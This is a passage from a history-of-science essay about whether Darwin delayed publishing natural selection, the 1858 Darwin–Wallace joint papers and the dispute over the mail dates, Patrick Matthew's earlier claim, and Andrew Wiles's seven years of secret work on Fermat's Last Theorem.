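*Mind the gap* (van Wyhe, 2007) re-examined the passages behind these claims. In his notebooks Darwin wrote that he feared "great evil" from "vast opposition in opinion", and reminded himself to mention the persecution of early astronomers. In 1838 he recorded a dream about a man who was hanged and came back to life, and Gruber took the man to be Darwin. In January 1844 Darwin told the botanist Joseph Hooker that he was almost convinced that species are not "(it is like confessing a murder) immutable". The next year he told Lyell that he had read an attack on *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous 1844 book arguing for evolution, "with fear & trembling".

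Most of these passages look weaker in context. The "vast opposition" concerned classification, and Darwin responded that he must work out his hypothesis and compare it with results. In the note on the astronomers, he goes on to say that scientists who hide their beliefs hold back the truth, which is a reason to publish. He described the dream as witty, and he was pleased to find that he had overlooked none of the arguments in the attack on *Vestiges*.

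Van Wyhe searched Darwin's letters for words such as "murder", "hanged" and "torture", and found that Darwin was joking whenever he did not mean them literally. Cambridge Digital Library's *Darwin-Hooker Letters* calls Darwin's remark about murder half joking, which seems about right. People joke about things that worry them, and the Darwin Correspondence Project describes Darwin as often uneasy about his theory and anxious about the row over *Vestiges*.

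The political argument has less support. In a comment on Allen Esterson's essay *Darwin's "Delay"* (Butterflies and Wheels, 2011), a reader who signed himself James Bradley argued that the 1840s were turbulent and that a man as conservative as Darwin must have worried about how radicals would use his theory. Esterson replied that he had searched Darwin's letters of the 1840s for comments on current politics and found only a disparaging remark about a reactionary newspaper. He also quoted the historian George Levine, who could find no reference in the published letters to the Chartists, the working-class campaigners for the vote who figure largely in Desmond and Moore's account. Bradley may still be right, but he inferred this worry from Darwin's circumstances, and Desmond and Moore needed evidence that Darwin felt it.

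Darwin did hold back one subject because of how people would react. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he wrote that he had collected notes on human origins for years but had been determined not to publish them, since they would "only add to the prejudices against my views". The two notebooks that dealt with human origins and materialism are the only ones from the 1830s that he marked "Private". Van Wyhe argues that since Darwin was so frank about this silence, he would have admitted to any other. It's a good argument, though the passage also shows that Darwin thought about hostile readers and planned around them.

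### Van Wyhe's case against a delay

Van Wyhe found no hint in Darwin's obituaries or early biographies that he had put off publishing. Darwin's son Francis edited his letters in 1887 and the early essays in 1909 without mentioning a postponement, though relatives may misjudge a man's fears or prefer not to print them. The idea that Darwin delayed began to appear only in the 1930s and 1940s, at first as speculation. Writers were already describing a fearful Darwin before his species notebooks came out in the 1960s, so historians did not get the idea from newly opened papers.

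Darwin also told many people that he believed in transmutation. Van Wyhe names some thirty, including relatives, Lyell, Hooker, and the anatomist Richard Owen, who strongly opposed the idea. Darwin told Hooker only about two months after they began writing to each other. Friends disagreed with him but did not shun him.

Darwin was open enough about his theory to pay people to copy it out. The village schoolmaster, Mr Fletcher, received £2 for a fair copy of the 1844 essay, and Ebenezer Norman copied a shorter outline in 1857. By contrast, Robert Chambers hid his authorship of *Vestiges*. He had his wife write out the whole manuscript so that nobody would recognize his handwriting, then sent it to the publisher through a friend in another city.

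Darwin had plenty of other work. Between 1839 and 1846 he published ten books: two editions of his travel journal, five volumes he edited on the animals of the *Beagle* voyage, and three on its geology. In October 1844, three months after he finished the essay, he told the naturalist Leonard Jenyns that he would not publish on species for several years because he was busy with the geology of South America. *Vestiges* came out the same month, too late to explain why he had put the essay aside.

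The best evidence in the debate is a forecast Darwin made in October 1846. He expected to spend some months, perhaps a year, on papers about marine animals, and then about five years on species, which would have meant publishing in about 1852 or 1853. Instead, the marine animals, mainly barnacles, took him eight years, including a year or two that he reckoned he had lost to illness. He began full-time work on species in September 1854, and van Wyhe estimates that the large book would have been ready by 1860. The species work was therefore running roughly to plan, and the delay came from the years spent on barnacles.

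Darwin also took decades to publish other work. The University of Cambridge's summary of the paper lists gaps of 27 years for his theory of inheritance, about 30 for his book on orchids, 37 for cross-fertilization and for his notes on his baby son's development, and 42 for his book on earthworms. Nobody attributes the earthworm delay to fear, so a long gap does not by itself show that he was afraid to publish. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because all of these works appeared after 1859, and the species theory was one of the things that had kept him from finishing them.

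In his autobiography Darwin wrote that he had "gained much by my delay in publishing" and lost nothing by it. He may have meant only that the work took a long time, not that he had avoided publishing it, because in the same book he used "delay" in that sense for two other works.

### The barnacles and the unsolved problems

Darwin spent eight years on barnacles. He began with one odd species he had found off Chile. To understand it he had to compare it with others, and within a few months he had decided to describe the whole group. The Swiss-born zoologist Louis Agassiz had said that science badly needed such a study. In 1849 Darwin reminded Hooker that Hooker's approval had helped persuade him to continue with the barnacles "and defer my species paper".

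Buchanan and Bradley (2017), in *Darwin's Delay*, accept much of van Wyhe's account but argue that Darwin did in effect delay his theory, because taking on the whole barnacle group guaranteed that the work would be long. They deny that the barnacles were a necessary preparation, since he did not choose them to solve problems about species and learned most of what he did from them after he had committed himself. In their view he wanted a credential. *Vestiges* was one of several blows that made him reconsider how much evidence he needed, and his doubts about his own standing are "difficult to separate from fear". They find that he was only "selectively and strategically" open about transmutation before the barnacle work, and far more open after it.

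A letter from 1845 supports them. Hooker had dismissed a French writer on species for not knowing what it was to be a specialist naturalist. Darwin replied that it was painfully true that hardly anyone had a right to examine the question "who has not minutely described many". A year later he started describing barnacles in detail. Van Wyhe quotes this letter himself, so he goes too far when he says there is no evidence that Darwin felt he needed more status or experience. But Darwin added in the same letter that he would attempt the species work anyway, and in October 1846 he forecast a short project, so if he wanted an excuse to put off his theory, he did not plan to put it off for long.

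The theory was also unfinished. Worker ants and bees are sterile, so they can't pass their useful instincts on to offspring, and Darwin at first thought this fatal to his whole theory. In November 1854 he decided that selection could act on the family, since the workers' fertile relatives carry the same inherited tendencies, but he was still weighing alternatives in 1857. He also had to explain why the descendants of one species split into several different ones. He compared nature with breeders, who produce new breeds by choosing which animals to mate. As Gibson (2025) points out, many contemporaries took breeding as evidence against him, because breeders had only ever produced varieties, not new species. He spent much of the 1850s breeding pigeons and testing how seeds could spread.

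The historian Robert Richards had already argued in 1983 that no single cause was enough. He thought many of the usual explanations were partly true, but gave most weight to Darwin's programme of work and to unsolved problems such as the sterile insects. His approach still seems the most sensible, and it leaves room for the professional self-doubt that Buchanan and Bradley describe. The debate continues. In *That Darwin Delayed the Publication of His Theory for Twenty Years* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by Kostas Kampourakis, van Wyhe restated his case in nearly the same words, including the claim that the evidence overwhelmingly contradicts a delay.

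### A statistical study of Darwin's reading

If Darwin needed the extra years to develop his argument, his reading from those years should have left traces in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2018), in *Quantitative and Qualitative Approaches to the Development of Darwin's Origin of Species*, looked for those traces. They collected the full texts of the English non-fiction on Darwin's list of the books he read from 1837 to 1860. They then trained a topic model, a statistical program that finds groups of words that often occur together, such as words about pigeons or geology, and describes each text as a mixture of these topics. With this model, they described the *Origin*, the 1842 sketch, the 1844 essay, an undated draft, and Wallace's essay.

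To compare texts they used Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how surprising a new text is to someone who expects more of what he has already read. If topic i makes up a share qᵢ of the earlier reading and pᵢ of the new text, the divergence in bits is

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ)

If a man's reading has been half about pigeons and half about geology, and he opens a book that is 90% pigeons and 10% geology, then D = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If he had read the 90% mixture first and then opened the evenly split one, D would be about 0.74 bits. Because D depends on the order of reading, it suits questions about sequence.

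Murdock and colleagues compared the *Origin* and its two earlier versions with Darwin's reading. Given what he had read up to any single date, the *Origin* was the most surprising of the three. But when they compared each version with what he had read by the time he wrote it, each was less surprising than the one before. The *Origin* was therefore closer to his reading up to 1859 than the 1844 essay was to his reading up to 1844. They conclude that the reading he did after 1844 was "materially relevant to what he eventually wrote".

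This supports the view that he used the years to build his case, though it can't show whether his reading shaped his argument or his argument shaped his reading. Darwin chose his own books, and he may have picked many of them to fill in an argument he had already planned. The study also can't show why he waited, because he could have read just as widely if he was afraid to publish. An earlier version, *The Development of Darwin's Origin of Species*, offered evidence for a "motivation" for the delay. The published text describes the evidence only as "relevant to another explanation" and acknowledges that it does not directly address his motivation.

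For Wallace's essay they used a related measure that gives the same answer in both directions. The essay was closer to Darwin's versions of 1842 and 1844 than to the *Origin*. Darwin had said that Wallace could not have written a better short abstract of the 1842 sketch, but in the model the essay was very slightly closer to the 1844 version, by just over a hundredth of a bit. Murdock's dissertation, *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), adds a comparison that takes account of order. In that comparison, Wallace's essay covered the topics of the 1842 sketch, but by 1844 Darwin had begun to go beyond Wallace's range. A topic model can show that two texts discuss variation and survival, but someone has to read them to see whether they propose the same mechanism.

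Of Darwin's texts, the undated draft was the least like the *Origin*, which slightly favours an old suggestion that he wrote it in 1839. But most scholars date it to between 1842 and 1844, and Darwin did not remember writing any sketch of the theory before June 1842.

### What he kept to himself

Darwin's workload and the unfinished state of his theory explain most of his twenty-year delay, and letters from the time document both. Caution about his standing among naturalists probably lengthened it, mainly by leading him to study barnacles first. The evidence that he hid the theory out of terror is poor.

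Whether Darwin's theory was secret depends on which of his two ideas is meant. Van Wyhe prefers to call his belief in transmutation "private", but even that may be too strong, since Darwin told about thirty people. A commenter signing as James Bradley objects that the list of these people does not show exactly what each one heard, and that several were close family. The list still shows that the belief was no secret among the naturalists Darwin knew.

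Darwin told friends that he believed species change, but van Wyhe writes that he "usually kept natural selection to himself". In 1844 he told Hooker that he thought he had found "the simple way" by which species become adapted, but did not say what it was. Later that year he invited Hooker and Jenyns to read his essay on species, yet according to the Darwin Correspondence Project Hooker did not get a copy until early 1847. Darwin recalled that he had tried once or twice to explain natural selection to able men, and failed. Van Wyhe suggests that he may have written vaguely about his work partly to preserve the novelty of his solution. If so, he was showing the caution that Merton found to be ordinary among scientists with an unfinished result.

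Lamarck and others had already published the idea that species change, so Darwin's private lead was in the mechanism, natural selection. He sent an outline of it to the American botanist Asa Gray in 1857, and Gray is the only person on van Wyhe's list whom Darwin is known to have asked to keep the theory secret.

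## What happened after Wallace's letter to Darwin

Darwin had two warnings that somebody else might publish his theory first. One was Wallace's paper *On the Law Which Has Regulated the Introduction of New Species*, published in September 1855 while Wallace was collecting birds and insects in the Malay Archipelago. Its law, quoted by the biologist George Beccaloni, was that a new species always appears close in place and time to an older one that it strongly resembles.

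The law suggests that new species descend from older ones nearby, but Wallace gave no mechanism because he had not yet thought of one. Mètode's *A slow yet extremely reflexive writer* reports that Darwin wrote "Nothing very new" in the margin, and "it seems all creation with him". Wallace's frequent use of the word "creation" may have misled Darwin, though even a careful reader would have found no natural selection in the paper.

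The other warning came from Lyell, who took Wallace's paper more seriously. In April 1856 Lyell stayed at Darwin's house in the village of Down in Kent, heard a brief explanation of natural selection, and told Darwin that someone would publish the idea before he did. Two weeks later he wrote urging Darwin to publish some small part of his data, on pigeons if he liked, and "out with the theory & let it take date".

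Darwin disliked the idea of publishing a short essay. In *To J. D. Hooker, 11 May [1856]* he agreed with Hooker that it might take away the novelty of his future book, which would "grieve me beyond everything". He soon gave up the short version and worked on the large book instead. Even a few printed pages in 1856 would have secured his claim before Wallace had the theory.

Wallace knew that Darwin was working on species, but not what Darwin had found. In January 1858 he told his friend Henry Walter Bates that Darwin's book might save him from writing more about his own hypothesis, or might cause him difficulty if Darwin had reached a different conclusion.

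### Wallace's essay

Wallace thought of natural selection during an attack of fever a few weeks later. Over three evenings he wrote it up in an essay of about 4,200 words, signed "Ternate, February, 1858". Ternate is a small island in what is now Indonesia. The essay, *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, responds to a standard argument against transmutation. Domestic varieties tend to revert to their parent form when left alone, so naturalists reasoned that wild varieties could never move far from theirs.

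Wallace calculated that a single pair of birds, breeding at a modest rate, would have nearly ten million descendants in fifteen years if nothing killed them early. (He later corrected this to more than two billion.) Bird populations don't grow like that, so he argued that enormous numbers must die every year, and that these must be the weakest. Most variations help or harm an animal at least slightly. An antelope with shorter legs, for example, is caught more often by big cats. A variety with a small advantage will therefore come to outnumber the others, and when drought or locusts strike, the weaker varieties will die out first, followed by the parent species. The surviving variety can't revert, because the old form could not compete with it. It then produces new varieties, and the process repeats.

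Darwin had used birds in the same way in 1844. He imagined eight pairs, only half of which rear young each year, four to each pair. If none die, the population doubles every year, and the original 16 birds become 16 × 2⁷ = 2,048 in seven years. Both men had drawn on Malthus, though only Darwin named him.

Darwin argued from what breeders had achieved with domestic animals to what nature could achieve, while Wallace insisted that we can learn nothing about wild animals from domestic ones. Darwin thought this was their only difference, and that it concerned how he had reached the theory rather than the theory itself.

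Some historians think people have exaggerated the similarity between Wallace's theory and Darwin's. In a comment published with Wallace's essay online, Peter Bowler argues that by "varieties" Wallace meant local populations, which biologists now call subspecies. On this reading, Wallace described competition between existing groups without explaining how they formed, whereas Darwin's theory depends on competition between individuals. The biologist John Reiss agrees that the two theories differ more than people say, but thinks Wallace's version was better in some ways. Wallace compared natural selection to the governor of a steam engine, which corrects irregularities almost before anyone notices them, and Reiss finds no real parallel to this in Darwin.

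Bowler has a point about the word, but Wallace also wrote about individuals. He described which animals in a population die, and explained the giraffe's neck by the survival of longer-necked animals when food ran short. Darwin, who knew his own theory best, thought the two overlapped enough that he had lost his originality, so it is fair to count Wallace's essay as an independent discovery of natural selection. Darwin had reached the idea after reading Malthus in September 1838, a little over nineteen years before Wallace.

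### The joint reading in July 1858

Wallace sent the essay to Darwin and asked him to show it to Lyell if he thought it important enough. This was lucky for Darwin, who might have learned of the essay only after publication if Wallace had sent it to the journal that printed his 1855 paper.

Darwin wrote in *To Charles Lyell, 18 [June 1858]* that Wallace's essay had arrived that day. "Your words have come true with a vengeance", he told Lyell, and all his originality, "whatever it may amount to, will be smashed". Wallace had not asked him to publish the essay, but Darwin meant to offer at once to send it to a journal. He consoled himself that his own book would keep its value, since "all the labour consists in the application of the theory".

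A week later Darwin was less resigned. In *To Charles Lyell, [25 June 1858]* he wrote that he would now be extremely glad to publish a sketch of about a dozen pages, but doubted that he could do so honourably. He would rather burn his whole book than have anyone think he had "behaved in a paltry spirit". The next day, in *To Charles Lyell, 26 [June 1858]*, he wrote that Wallace could fairly object that Darwin had not intended to publish until he received Wallace's ideas, and was now using them to stop Wallace from getting ahead. Darwin added that it seemed hard to lose his priority of many years, but he wasn't sure that this changed the justice of the case.

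Lyell and Hooker proposed to present papers by both men to the Linnean Society, a London society of naturalists. By then Darwin could hardly attend to the matter. Scarlet fever had killed three children in the village, and his baby son Charles fell ill on 23 June and died on the 28th. Darwin sent the papers by a servant and wrote in *To J. D. Hooker, [29 June 1858]*, "I daresay all is too late. I hardly care about it."

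The Society heard the papers on the evening of 1 July. Some accounts give 30 June, the date on Lyell and Hooker's covering letter, as the day they submitted them. *Further details concerning the Darwin–Wallace presentation to the Linnean Society in 1858* argues from the Society's ledger that they submitted them on 1 July itself. The published version, Darwin and Wallace's *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties*, gives the order:

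1. the covering letter from Lyell and Hooker
2. an extract from Darwin's essay of 1844
3. an abstract of Darwin's letter to Asa Gray of September 1857
4. Wallace's essay of February 1858

Lyell and Hooker explained that they had put the papers in order of date, which placed Darwin's first. Darwin told Hooker in *To J. D. Hooker, 13 [July 1858]* that he had expected his own material to be only an appendix to Wallace's. He also confessed that he had thought himself above caring about priority but had found himself "mistaken & punished". Before his friends stepped in, he had written half a letter to Wallace giving up his claim entirely.

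The covering letter stated that both authors had "unreservedly placed their papers in our hands". That was untrue of Wallace, who knew nothing about the meeting. Nobody had asked him, and his answer would have taken five months, since letters took about 75 days each way. Van Wyhe (2023) nevertheless lists the claim that Darwin's colleagues published the essay without Wallace's consent as a historical error. Wallace approved when he found out, telling his mother in October that the reading "insures me the acquaintance of these eminent men on my return home" (quoted in Epsilon, an online collection of scientists' letters).

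Lyell and Hooker treated Wallace generously compared with how Newton's committee treated his rival, and they did not hide Wallace's work. But they were Darwin's friends, and they settled Wallace's claim for him. Wallace was later pleased with their decision, which makes it look better, but he could hardly have undone it.

### The dispute over when the letter arrived

Neither Wallace's original manuscript nor his original covering letter has survived, so historians have to infer from other evidence when they reached Darwin. A letter from Wallace to Frederick Bates, Henry's brother, left Ternate on the steamer of 9 March and reached Leicester on 3 June. If the essay travelled on the same ship, Darwin would probably have received it about two weeks before he told Lyell it had come.

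Some writers have used this gap to accuse Darwin of theft. According to Scientific American's *Shipping Timetables Debunk Darwin Plagiarism Accusations*, the most extreme accusation came from Roy Davies, a former BBC documentary-maker, who claimed in a 2008 book that Darwin had plagiarized Wallace and lied about the date.

Van Wyhe and Rookmaaker (2012), in *A new theory to explain the receipt of Wallace’s Ternate Essay*, answered that Wallace posted the essay a month later. In his autobiography Wallace recalled asking Darwin to show it to Lyell, "who had thought so highly of my former paper". He could have learned of Lyell's opinion only from a letter Darwin wrote on 22 December 1857, which reached Ternate on the March steamer. The steamer may have stopped for as little as an hour, and none of Wallace's surviving letters from Ternate answers a letter by the same boat that brought it. He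 would therefore have replied by the April boat. Using newspapers and postal records, van Wyhe and Rookmaaker traced that mail through every change of ship:

| | Letter to Bates | April mail |
|---|---|---|
| Left Ternate | 9 March | About 5 April |
| Reached Singapore | 21 April | 30 April |
| Reached London | 3 June | 17 June |
| Delivered | 3 June, Leicester | 18 June, Down |

They argue that Darwin could not have known of this unbroken connection, so the match supports his word.

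The librarian and Wallace scholar Charles Smith is not convinced that Wallace waited a month to send the essay. *A Further Look at the 1858 Wallace-Darwin Mail Delivery Question* (Smith 2013) collects five recollections in which Wallace said he sent it by the next post. One adds that the post would leave "in a day or two", and none mentions a month's wait. Smith thinks Wallace included the remark about Lyell in his autobiography to remind readers who Lyell was. *Alfred Russel Wallace notes 6* (Smith 2015) adds a 1908 speech in which Wallace said he had conceived, written and sent off the essay "all within one week". Smith suggests that Wallace left the packet for the March boat before he read Darwin's letter.

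Wallace first recorded his memories at least eleven years after the events, and Smith admits that some of them combine separate letters. Even so, nobody has direct evidence that Wallace posted the essay in April. The mail timetable fits Darwin's date of 18 June, but this is weaker support than it seems, because *The Times* announced when the eastern mails arrived and Darwin could have invented a date by picking the day after one reached London. That would have been an elaborate precaution, though, and he had no obvious reason to expect anyone to check. Smith also accepts that a packet posted in March could have gone astray and arrived in mid-June. The date of 18 June is probably right, but the postal evidence can't prove it.

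An earlier arrival of Wallace's letter would not mean that Darwin stole his theory. Darwin had already described natural selection in a letter to Gray in September 1857, along with the principle of divergence, which explains how one species splits into several. If varied forms use different food and places, more of them can live in the same area, so the most different offspring tend to do best. Gray's letter was in America months before Wallace wrote his essay. In *1 July 1858*, Davies (2013) discussed Wallace's earlier letters to Darwin. They might have influenced what Darwin added in the 1850s, but not his 1844 essay, which he wrote before the two men corresponded.

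### What Darwin's papers were worth

Darwin's 1844 essay and his letter to Gray proved that he had found the theory independently, although he had written neither for that purpose. Hooker had pencilled notes on a copy of the essay, and Darwin sent it to him "solely that you may see by your own handwriting that you did read it". The letter to Gray was even better proof, because it had left Darwin's hands and was among the papers of an American botanist who had no part in the affair.

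In their covering letter, Lyell and Hooker wrote that Darwin had sketched the theory in 1839 and that Hooker had read it in 1844, but the actual dates were 1842 and early 1847. Darwin had given the same wrong dates in a note on the manuscript. Both mistakes made his claim look older, though even by the correct dates he was more than ten years ahead of Wallace.

The papers also let Darwin write quickly. By his own later account, which PBS quotes, he was about halfway through a work three or four times as long as the *Origin*. In July 1858 he planned to reduce it to an abstract of 30 journal pages, though he wondered how he could. The abstract grew into a book that took him thirteen months. He already had the facts, the order of the argument and the draft chapters, so much of the work was condensing. Wallace had no such manuscript, and he stayed in the Malay Archipelago until 1862.

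*On the Origin of Species* came out on 24 November 1859. Today in History's *Darwin Publishes Natural Selection* gives the first printing as 1,250 copies. Booksellers took them all almost immediately. Beddall notes in *Wallace's Annotated Copy of Darwin's Origin of Species* that a second printing followed in December.

### Why the papers failed and the book succeeded

According to Freeman's introduction to *On the Tendency of Species to form Varieties*, the Linnean Society meeting where the joint papers were read was largely concerned with the death of the botanist Robert Brown, and the papers aroused little interest. Neither Darwin nor Wallace attended. Hooker later remembered a more excited audience that held back from attacking the theory out of respect for Lyell. The Society's journal published the papers in August, and the *Zoologist* reprinted them that year, but few naturalists responded.

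Darwin had foreseen one reason for this. He warned Hooker that his letter to Gray gave only the means of change and "does not touch on reasons for believing species do change". Most naturalists still thought species were fixed, and the papers offered them an explanation for something they did not believe happened. The *Origin* gave them reasons to believe it, from fossils, the distribution of animals and plants, embryos, and useless organs left over from ancestors. It also dealt with objections at length.

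In a talk summarized in Why Evolution Is True's *John van Whye debunks Darwin myths* (2016), van Wyhe argued that the 1858 papers had no effect on science and that Darwin's book changed people's minds. Within a decade, he said, nearly everyone in England accepted most of its ideas, although acceptance of natural selection itself took much longer, into the 1900s. If that is right, Darwin's evidence at first did much more to persuade people of transmutation, which others had already proposed in print, than of natural selection, the mechanism he had kept to himself.

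Darwin also had advantages unrelated to evidence. He was a well-known naturalist, while Wallace earned his living by selling specimens. Darwin's friends were among the most influential scientists in the country, and he was in England to answer letters and send out copies while Wallace was on the other side of the world.

The papers of 1858 carried Darwin's name, Lyell and Hooker sponsored them, and Darwin was in England when they appeared, yet they changed few minds. This suggests that his standing and friends were not enough without *On the Origin of Species*. The comparison is rough, because a book from a London publisher reaches many more people than a paper in a specialist journal, and a book by an unknown collector might have had a worse reception. Darwin's position also helped him gather his evidence, since he had private money, decades of free time, and correspondents all over the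 world who answered his questions.

Darwin's friends mattered most in securing his priority. By his own account, he would have ceded it to Wallace without them, and natural selection might now be known by Wallace's name. Darwin would probably still have written *On the Origin of Species*, the book that convinced people.

### Patrick Matthew's appendix

Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit grower, published the idea of natural selection before either Darwin or Wallace. It appeared in his 1831 book *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*, which was about growing trees for warships. In passages scattered through the text and an appendix, he explained that living things produce far more young than can survive, that the weaker and less suited die early, and that this process adapts the rest to their circumstances. He thought it could produce new species, particularly after great catastrophes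 had wiped out competitors.

Matthew did not develop the idea or collect evidence for it. The gardening writer John Loudon mentioned in a review that the appendix discussed the origin of species, but naturalists took no notice. In April 1860, after reading a review of the *Origin*, Matthew claimed the theory in the *Gardeners' Chronicle* and quoted his own text. Darwin replied in the same paper that Matthew had anticipated him by many years. He added that nobody should be surprised that he had never heard of Matthew's account, given its brevity and where it had appeared. Darwin acknowledged Matthew in later editions of the *Origin*.

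Strictly speaking, Darwin never had a private lead in natural selection, because Patrick Matthew had already published the idea in a book on ship timber when Darwin opened his first notebook on species. In practice, Darwin had a lead over nearly all other naturalists, because they had not read the book.

Matthew's obscurity supports the view that a bare statement of the theory was worth little. But he also lacked Darwin's reputation and scientific friends, and he had published the idea where few naturalists would look for it, so his case alone can't show that Darwin succeeded because of his evidence. Matthew himself partly agreed that the bare idea was worth little. In a second letter to the *Gardeners' Chronicle*, he wrote that the idea had come to him as self-evident, and that Darwin, who had worked it out slowly from the facts, seemed to deserve more merit. He still called himself the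 discoverer of natural selection on his later title pages.

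## Wiles's seven years of secret work on Fermat's Last Theorem

Rivals eventually made the discoveries that Newton, Scheele, Gauss and Darwin had left unpublished, but nobody proved Fermat's Last Theorem before Andrew Wiles. Wiles, an English mathematician at Princeton University, started work on it in 1986 and told almost no one until 1993. Unlike Darwin, who already had his answer, Wiles spent nearly all of those seven years looking for a proof.

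In about 1637 the French lawyer and mathematician Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that the equation

xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ

has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. (If n is 2 there are many, such as 3² + 4² = 5².) He added that he had a marvellous proof, which the margin was too narrow to contain. Nobody ever found it, and in NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, an interview for an American television series, Wiles says he thinks Fermat fooled himself.

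### From Fermat's equation to elliptic curves

Wiles proved the theorem by way of elliptic curves, which come from cubic equations in two unknowns, such as y² + y = x³ − x². Mathematicians study such an equation by choosing a prime number p, keeping only remainders on division by p, and counting the pairs (x, y) that satisfy it. Modular forms are functions with an extraordinary number of symmetries, and they seem to have nothing to do with these counts. One of them begins

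q − 2q² − q³ + 2q⁴ + q⁵ + 2q⁶ − 2q⁷ + …

Yet its coefficients match the counts for this curve:

| Prime p | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions, N | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| p − N | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Coefficient of qᵖ | −2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |

The match continues for every prime, and a curve with a matching modular form is called modular. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture states that every elliptic curve with rational coefficients is modular. It grew out of questions that the Japanese mathematician Yutaka Taniyama posed in 1955.

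In 1984 the German mathematician Gerhard Frey saw a connection with Fermat. Mathematicians had long since dealt with n = 3 and n = 4, so they only had to rule out primes from 5 upwards. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose Fermat was wrong, so that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c.
2. Use them to write down the elliptic curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ). The right-hand side is zero when x is 0, aᵖ or −bᵖ. The distances between these points are aᵖ, bᵖ and aᵖ + bᵖ, which equals cᵖ. It is very strange for all three to be pth powers.
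3. Frey suspected that such a strange curve could not be modular. Kenneth Ribet, of the University of California, Berkeley, proved this in 1986.
4. If the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture is true, the curve must be modular. It can't be both, so it doesn't exist, and neither do a, b and c.

Frey's curve is also semistable, which means roughly that when its equation is reduced to remainders after division by a prime number, the resulting curve may cross itself but never has a sharp cusp. Proving the conjecture for semistable curves alone would therefore be enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the Abel Prize (2021) citation for Wiles.

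### How Wiles kept his work secret

Wiles had wanted to prove the theorem since he was ten. As a professional he had put it aside, because he could have spent years on it and got nowhere. When a friend mentioned Ribet's result in the late summer of 1986, Wiles decided to return to the theorem. The Taniyama–Shimura conjecture was part of mainstream mathematics, so even a partial proof would be worth having.

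Math with Bad Drawings' *Three Rules for Tackling a World Famous Math Problem* (2017) reports a talk in which Wiles said he had told one or two people at the start, although accounts often say that he told only his wife, Nada. They kept asking for news, and he compared answering them to giving weather forecasts on the BBC. After that he stopped discussing the work. He worked in his attic, gave up most conferences and cut his teaching to a minimum. He also gradually published research he had saved up, so that he seemed to be working on other things. His colleague Peter Sarnak wondered whether Wiles had run out of ideas.

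Wiles says he worked in secret because he needed "undivided concentration, which too many spectators would have destroyed". In the NOVA documentary *The Proof* (1997), he adds that he did not fear competition for the first several years, because he did not think anyone, himself included, really knew how to prove the conjecture.

In *The extraordinary story of Fermat's Last Theorem*, the documentary's director, Singh (1997), writes that Wiles must also have craved glory, and feared that a rival would hear of his progress, add the last piece and take the prize. Singh does not quote Wiles saying this, and Wiles had little for a rival to complete in the early years. The explanation is more plausible for the later years, which Wiles's remark about competition does not cover.

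Wiles planned to compare elliptic curves with modular forms by counting them. Nobody had managed to count the curves directly, so he replaced them with Galois representations, which describe how the symmetries of algebraic equations rearrange certain points on a curve. Modular forms also produce Galois representations, and he had to show that every representation from a curve also came from a modular form. He took about three years to find a way to count the representations. He then tried to prove the upper limit he needed using Iwasawa theory, which he had studied as a student, but got stuck.

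In 1991 Wiles went to a conference in Boston to catch up on recent work. John Coates, his former supervisor, told him about a new paper by a student, Matthias Flach, that extended a method of the mathematician Kolyvagin. The extended method seemed exactly right for Wiles's problem. Wiles told Coates nothing about his own work.

By January 1993, Wiles needed someone to check the argument. He chose Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague who was an expert in the methods. Katz believes that Wiles also trusted him to keep the work secret. As cover, Wiles announced a graduate course called "Calculations on Elliptic Curves". The students did not know what the calculations were for, and after a few weeks only Katz was still coming. The lectures revealed no errors.

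The proof still did not cover a few families of curves. In late May, Wiles read a sentence in a paper by Barry Mazur and realized that he could handle them by switching from the prime 3, which he had been using to study the curves, to the prime 5. This let him link each remaining curve to another that he had already proved to be modular.

### The announcement, the gap and the repair

Wiles gave three lectures at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge on 21–23 June 1993. Their title did not mention Fermat, but rumours spread and the audience grew from about 40 to 60. At the end of the last lecture he wrote the theorem on the board and said, "I think I'll stop there". 21stC's *Last theorem, first page* reports that the Institute's deputy director left to draft a press release but found that e-mail had already spread the news around the world.

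Wiles claimed a proof of the Shimura-Taniyama-Weil conjecture only for semistable curves. Darmon (2007) reports in *A Proof of the Full Shimura-Taniyama-Weil Conjecture Is Announced* that four other mathematicians proved the remaining cases six years later.

Wiles submitted a 200-page manuscript to the journal *Inventiones Mathematicae*, which divided it among six reviewers. One of them, Katz, spent July and August checking his part line by line with a French colleague, Luc Illusie, and e-mailed Wiles a question almost every day. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* reports that in late August one of Wiles's answers did not satisfy them. By the end of September Wiles knew that the problem was fundamental. His extension of Flach's method depended on a construction called an Euler system, which he could not complete. Without it he could not establish the upper limit on the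 number of representations that his proof required.

He kept this to himself until early December, when he posted a notice on a computer bulletin board. *A report on Wiles' Cambridge lectures*, by Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg, notes that Fermat's Last Theorem depended on the unfinished calculation but that some of his other new results did not.

Other mathematicians wanted the details so they could try to fill the gap, but according to Singh, Wiles adamantly refused. That June, Pringle (1994) reported in *Professor puzzles near pinnacle of 'maths Everest'* that some colleagues were starting to doubt that Wiles could fill it. Pringle also quoted the mathematician André Weil, who had compared the theorem to Everest and said that a man who stops 100 yards short has not climbed it. By that standard, whoever filled the gap could claim the proof, so Wiles had a strong reason to withhold the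 manuscript.

Early in 1994 Wiles brought in Richard Taylor, a Cambridge mathematician who had been his student and was one of the reviewers. They tried one modification after another without success. By the end of the summer Wiles was ready to give up, but Taylor suggested they continue for another month. On 19 September, while trying to understand why Flach's method failed, Wiles saw that the obstacle was what he needed to make his earlier approach using Iwasawa theory work.

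Wiles announced the repaired proof in October. He set out the main argument in *Modular elliptic curves and Fermat's Last Theorem*, and he and Taylor proved the missing step in a second paper. Both appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics* in May 1995. Faltings points out in *The Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by R. Taylor and A. Wiles* (1995) that the second paper goes around the gap rather than closing it.

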